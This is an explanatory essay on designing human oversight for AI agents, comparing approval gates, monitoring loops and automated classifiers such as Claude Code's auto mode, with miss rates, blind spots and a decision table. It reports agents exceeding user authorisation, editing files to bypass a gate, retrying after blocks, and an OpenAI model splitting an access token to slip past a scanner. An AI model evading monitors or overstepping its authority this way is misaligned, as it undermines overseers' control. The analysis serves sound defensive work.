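A designer who has worked out which duty applies still has to show that the design meets it. A manual with a picture of the stop button shows only that the button exists. For the instalment program and the refund agent, the shop could keep a file like this:

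| What the shop has to show | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Nothing gets round the gate | A regular comparison of the bank's records with the approval log, listing any payment without an approval |
| Silence blocks the action | Records of tests in which nobody answered, and in which the approval queue was down |
| The stop acts in time | The time-to-harm calculation and the result of every drill, including the failures |
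| The state after a stop is safe | A list of what each test stop left unfinished, and how long staff took to put it right |
| Reviewers catch errors | Results from planted requests, together with the rate of false refusals |
| Overseers have real authority | Staff rotas, written powers, and cases in which somebody refused or stopped, with what happened to them next |

The comparison in the first row matters because an approval log records only what went through the gate, so it will look perfect even if vouchers bypass the queue. The last row is unusual, but if a single clerk got into trouble for a justified stop, others can become much less willing to use their written authority to stop.

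Each record should identify the version of the model, the software and the screen that staff were using, since a drill run before an update may not be valid evidence about the current system. For individual decisions, the shop should record what the reviewer saw as well as what they decided. Otherwise nobody can later tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on a misleading screen.

The AI Act requires suppliers and users to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suppliers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Remote biometric identification systems must also log who verified each match, so an inspector can check the two-person gate directly. Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, went out for comment in May. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, goes through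 Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

Checking that documents exist is much easier than checking that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a hard choice between checklists, which are simple but may pass ineffective oversight, and experiments with real overseers, which cost far more and depend on the setting. The shop can use both. A checklist is enough to check whether the queue fails closed, but only a test with clerks can show whether they notice a bad decision.

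### Whether the duties make weak oversight respectable

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a fault that the agency or its supplier built in.

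The evidence on approvers and watchers mostly supports Green's first claim. That claim is a problem for the AI Act, which calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because awareness alone is a weak remedy. The Tempe crash partly fits the second claim, since investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, though they also blamed Uber.

The Act doesn't depend on the overseer alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a supplier has met the other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and risk management. But a supplier under pressure can still treat human oversight as a reason to do less to meet those requirements.

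A better reply is to accept Green's evidence and change the duty so that the law requires proof that overseers catch errors. A stop button and a job title would then no longer be enough to comply. Removing the duty would not make the algorithm more accurate, and it would take away the one person who might correct an obvious mistake in a particular case. Green proposes something similar, in effect an approval gate before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

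How well this reply works depends on who examines the proof. Under the AI Act, suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a weak test may go unchallenged until something goes wrong. California's proposal to have outsiders verify a shutoff repeatedly is stronger on this point, if the legislature adopts it. In the meantime, the shop can apply Green's standard to itself. If its clerks catch hardly any of the bad instalment decisions planted in their queue, it shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, and it should decide whether the program is accurate enough to use on its own.

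## Choosing between loops, gates and a combination

Most oversight laws leave designers some freedom to choose between approval gates and monitoring loops. People who build and study AI agents disagree about which to rely on. Some want an approval gate before any action that might do harm. Others would rather let the agent work while a person watches. A third group would have a program decide which actions to approve, and a fourth would combine all three approaches. They disagree partly because they have different actions in mind, and an action that could leak a customer database needs different controls from one that could leave a clumsy sentence in a draft.

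### Gates first

The argument for gates is that some harm is permanent, so only a check before an action takes effect can prevent it. For the same reason, machine builders lock the door to a machine that takes too long to stop.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the check on an agent comes too late. They gave a coding agent 102 innocent requests, each of which involved running a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Under YoloFS, an existing system, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could undo them. Under the researchers' own system, Caper, each command ran in a sealed workspace, and a separate model read a report of the effects before the software kept them or restored the old state.

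With YoloFS, 35.3 per cent of tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8 per cent with Caper. The agent undid something in 66 of the YoloFS runs, but of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. On another set of 682 tasks, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked passwords, because a leak cannot be undone.

The two systems differ both in when the judgement is made and in who makes it, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from timing. Caper's approver is a model, so boredom doesn't affect it. A human approver may catch very little, as Anthropic's testers showed, and the refund shop would need twenty clerks to approve every refund.

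If only a few actions need a gate, as supporters of gates can reply, something still has to identify those actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists how to do this as an open question for agents that ask for approval only before consequential actions, along with how to stop people approving requests without reading them.

### Loops first

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that people can oversee an agent well without approving each thing it does, provided they can step in when it matters. It advised against laws that require approval for every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

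Part of its evidence was that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. It also examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that is typical, a person who approves every action spends over 99 per cent of their attention on actions that somebody could correct later.

The remaining 0.8 per cent is the weak point, because it comes to about 8,000 actions in that sample. A watcher can prevent harm from these only if the harm comes some time after the action. The figure is also a model's estimate, made without information about the whole system around each agent. Being able to reverse an action does not reduce its harm if nobody notices it.

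Feng and colleagues describe the extreme case of this position, an agent whose user can only read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for work so complex that a person who stepped in would make it worse.

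Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory also suggests that monitoring an agent in real time isn't enough. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) treats it as one of three necessary practices, each with its own limits. The others are auditing, which means reconstructing what the agent did, and steering, which means setting its task, permissions and working conditions beforehand.

### Automated gates

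A program can check every action before it happens and leave people only the exceptions. By August 2026, Anthropic had made this the default for most users of its coding agent. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, did the same for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, so asking too often creates its own safety problem.

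Cursor's checking program blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer alternative by itself, so only about 7 per cent of conversations involve an interruption. The program can also open a file before deciding whether the agent may run it. But Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of unsafe actions the program catches. The low interruption rate doesn't show that the program is effective, because a program that approved every action would cause no interruptions either.

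The main worry about automated gates is that their mistakes are systematic. A tired clerk may miss a bad refund one day and catch a similar one the next, but a program that can't detect a certain kind of action will miss it every time.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic has published enough about its automated gate, auto mode, to show how one works. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an action goes through these steps:

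1. The user's own rules apply first, and can allow the action, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever program it likes.
2. Most reading of files goes ahead without review, and so does editing files in the working folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes most commands and anything sent over the network.
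4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the text returned by the agent's tools. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and a web page could contain hostile instructions. But without this text, the classifier lacks some facts. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

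In the original design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons carefully about anything it has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But in a test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

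In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In the shop, the same mistake would be treating "sort out Tuesday's complaints" as permission to refund everyone who complained.

A user can lift many blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute refusals. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action doesn't run.

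After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. This limit matters because an agent can try again after a block. If each attempt had an 11 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 30 per cent in three attempts and about 90 per cent in twenty. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real chances may be lower.

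Returning to manual approval also requires someone at the keyboard. In the original design, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. In the current design, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying. An organization that runs its agent overnight should therefore add its own stop.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight, so the automated gate partly replaces another safeguard.

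### How much an automated gate catches

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's 89 per cent block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer, unlike the human testers' rate. But the test commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, which favours a program that looks for known kinds of danger.

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on much harder tasks. Each task made the user's aim clear, but not which files or systems the agent could touch or how risky the work was. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

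One reason was that the classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, because they were edits to files in the project. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying file instead, which had the same effect. On these clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. Among the 160 actions the classifier did see, it missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the good ones.

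Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were unlike ordinary use, so the 81 per cent miss rate isn't typical. The edits the classifier never saw are still a failure of complete mediation, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix that. The current version still lets most edits in the working folder through because, Anthropic says, users can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. That is reasonable for code that somebody will read before release, but it works less well for a price list that the shop's website reads every minute.

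A command's wording can also hide what it does. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard "clean" command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another. They ran auto mode on their 102 dangerous tasks, with another company's model as the classifier, and 62.7 per cent ended in harm. When Caper handled the approvals in the same software, 6.9 per cent did. Because the model was substituted, the experiment tests the design rather than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

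Caper did better because its approver had more information, not because it was stricter. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Caper's approver wrongly blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins without a report of the command's effects, and 1 per cent with one. The shop could similarly work out what a request would change in the order and bank records before releasing it. Any trial run has to stay sealed off, though, because software cannot roll back a payment the bank has received. A hostile program might also detect the trial and behave well until it is over.

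In real use, Anthropic found serious, unrequested harm in 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions, against 6.3 per cent of flagged manual ones. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but the rates cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so auto mode could still be worse overall. For example, if the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Anthropic hasn't published the share flagged in each mode. It also looked only at accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users had chosen their own mode.

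The evidence favours auto mode over a person who clicks "approve" out of habit. It doesn't show that auto mode beats a careful reviewer when the user's permission is ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Harm made of harmless steps

Suppose the refund agent changes the email address on a customer's account, resets the password and sends a 50-dollar voucher to the new address. Each step is routine, and a clerk who saw them an hour apart would probably approve all three. Together, they could give a stranger the customer's account and the voucher.

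*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the problem as a sequence of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together break a safety rule. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains passwords and then sends an email. A gate that checks one action at a time will allow both steps, however accurate it is. A stricter gate could stop the sequence only by blocking ordinary emails or ordinary reading.

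An agent can also learn what a gate detects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. In its comments, the model described this as a way around the scanner.

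OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. However, OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the replays don't show how well the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

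Judging a sequence of actions involves different questions from judging a single action. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains models to check agents, includes instructions for both. The judge of a single action decides whether the action stays within the agent's authority and avoids clearly harmful side effects. The judge of a whole run must also work out what happened, whose goal the run served and which step first went wrong.

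*PASTABench* (2026) points out that some methods reach a verdict only when the run is over, which makes them audits. Even a correct verdict can then come too late. One way to avoid this is to run the sequence check at the commit point. The shop's software could review everything the agent had done to an account before releasing a voucher from it. This check would still be a gate, so a designer who wants sequence monitoring doesn't have to give up gates.

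It is harder to decide how much the monitor should read. If it reads the documents the agent has opened, it can detect passwords in them, but it is also exposed to any hostile instructions they contain. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier got worse at catching overreach when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. One compromise is to give the monitor facts about a document instead of its text. For instance, Caper's report records that a command printed something resembling a password but omits the password itself.

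### Layers

The remaining option is to put gates on a few actions, monitor the rest and set limits around everything. European trading law already requires such a mix. Data & Society's three practices also form layers. Wu and colleagues recommend combining Caper with sealed environments and, for high-stakes actions, human review.

The attraction is that one layer can catch what another misses. Suppose an automated gate misses 11 per cent of bad actions, as auto mode did, and a monitor misses 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 bad actions, the gate lets 110 through. If the monitor is as good at catching these as any others, it misses 40 per cent of them, leaving 44:

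0.11 × 0.40 = 0.044, or 4.4 per cent

This multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. The second number should be the monitor's miss rate on actions that got past the gate, and those actions may be the hardest to spot.

| Share of the gate's misses that the monitor also misses | Bad actions that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 44 |
| 70% | 77 |
| 100% (the monitor shares all the gate's blind spots) | 110 |

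In the last row the monitor adds nothing, although it still catches 60 per cent of bad actions when the shop tests it separately.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the human testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only six. Adding the testers to auto mode would therefore have reduced the share missed only from 11 per cent to 10.4 per cent. The commands that auto mode's classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too.

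Programs can also miss the same things for simpler reasons. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined six tools that use AI to search code for security flaws. Four of them skipped the same file because its name had no extension such as ".py". Running all four would have given no more protection against the flaw in that file than running one.

Giving the layers different information helps. If the shop's gate reads the agent's request, its monitor should compare the bank's records with the customers' payments instead of reading the request again. To measure the overlap between the two layers' misses, the shop can run planted bad requests through a test copy of the gate and give the monitor only those that pass. If the gate misses 11 per cent, the shop needs about 900 planted requests to get 100 misses.

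The monitor also has to catch bad actions in time. If it detects 66 of the gate's 110 misses but half of those alarms come after the money has gone, 77 bad actions still cause losses. The outer limit helps here because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. If each bad action is a 10,000-dollar bulk refund, 44 of them lose 440,000 dollars and 110 lose 1.1 million. A cap of 100,000 dollars a day limits any one day's loss to that amount, whatever the other layers miss.

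Each layer also adds false alarms. If the gate blocks 0.4 per cent of good refunds and the monitor flags another 1 per cent, an agent that issues 7,200 refunds an hour produces about 100 false alarms an hour. Checking them at two minutes each would keep more than three clerks busy.

The more serious objection is that layers can make everyone less careful, because each person expects another control to catch the mistake. At Citigroup, none of the layers that relied on someone heeding a warning or alert stopped any of the $444 billion basket. A designer should therefore count a layer only if it has caught errors when tested on its own, including errors that the other layers missed.

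### A decision table

Layers are the best default for an agent that takes many kinds of action, but each kind needs its own arrangement. The table starts with whether a tested stop can act before the harm occurs, because otherwise watching won't prevent it. When several steps combine to do harm, the designer should treat them as one action and check it before the first irreversible step.

A reviewer is good enough if the benefit of catching errors outweighs the time the reviewer takes and the harm from wrongful refusals. An organization can check this through tests with planted errors and timed drills, but not from job titles or years of experience.

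| Can a tested stop act before the harm? | Can someone undo the action cheaply? | How many actions are there? | How good are the reviewers or watchers? | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any number | They find errors while undoing is still possible | Monitoring loop, with notice and undo |
| Yes | No | Any number | They pass timed drills | Monitoring loop with a stop, and a limit on total loss |
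| Yes | No | Any number | They fail timed drills | Automatic stop, and a limit on total loss |
| No | Yes | Any number | Any | Automated gate, a limit on the total, and correction afterwards |
| No | No | Few | They catch enough planted errors | Human gate, after an automated check |
| No | No | Few | They miss too many | Automated gate, with a better screen or different reviewers before anyone relies on human approval |
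| No | No | Many | They can handle the exceptions | Automated gate, a limit on the total, and people for the exceptions |
| No | No | Any number | Neither people nor programs catch enough | Take the action away from the agent |

The shop's bulk refunds belong in the fifth row if its clerks do well on planted requests, and in the sixth if they don't. Its 50-dollar refunds start in the seventh row. These refunds move up to the second row if the shop holds each one for five minutes and its clerks pass their drills, because a clerk can then stop a payment before the bank receives it.
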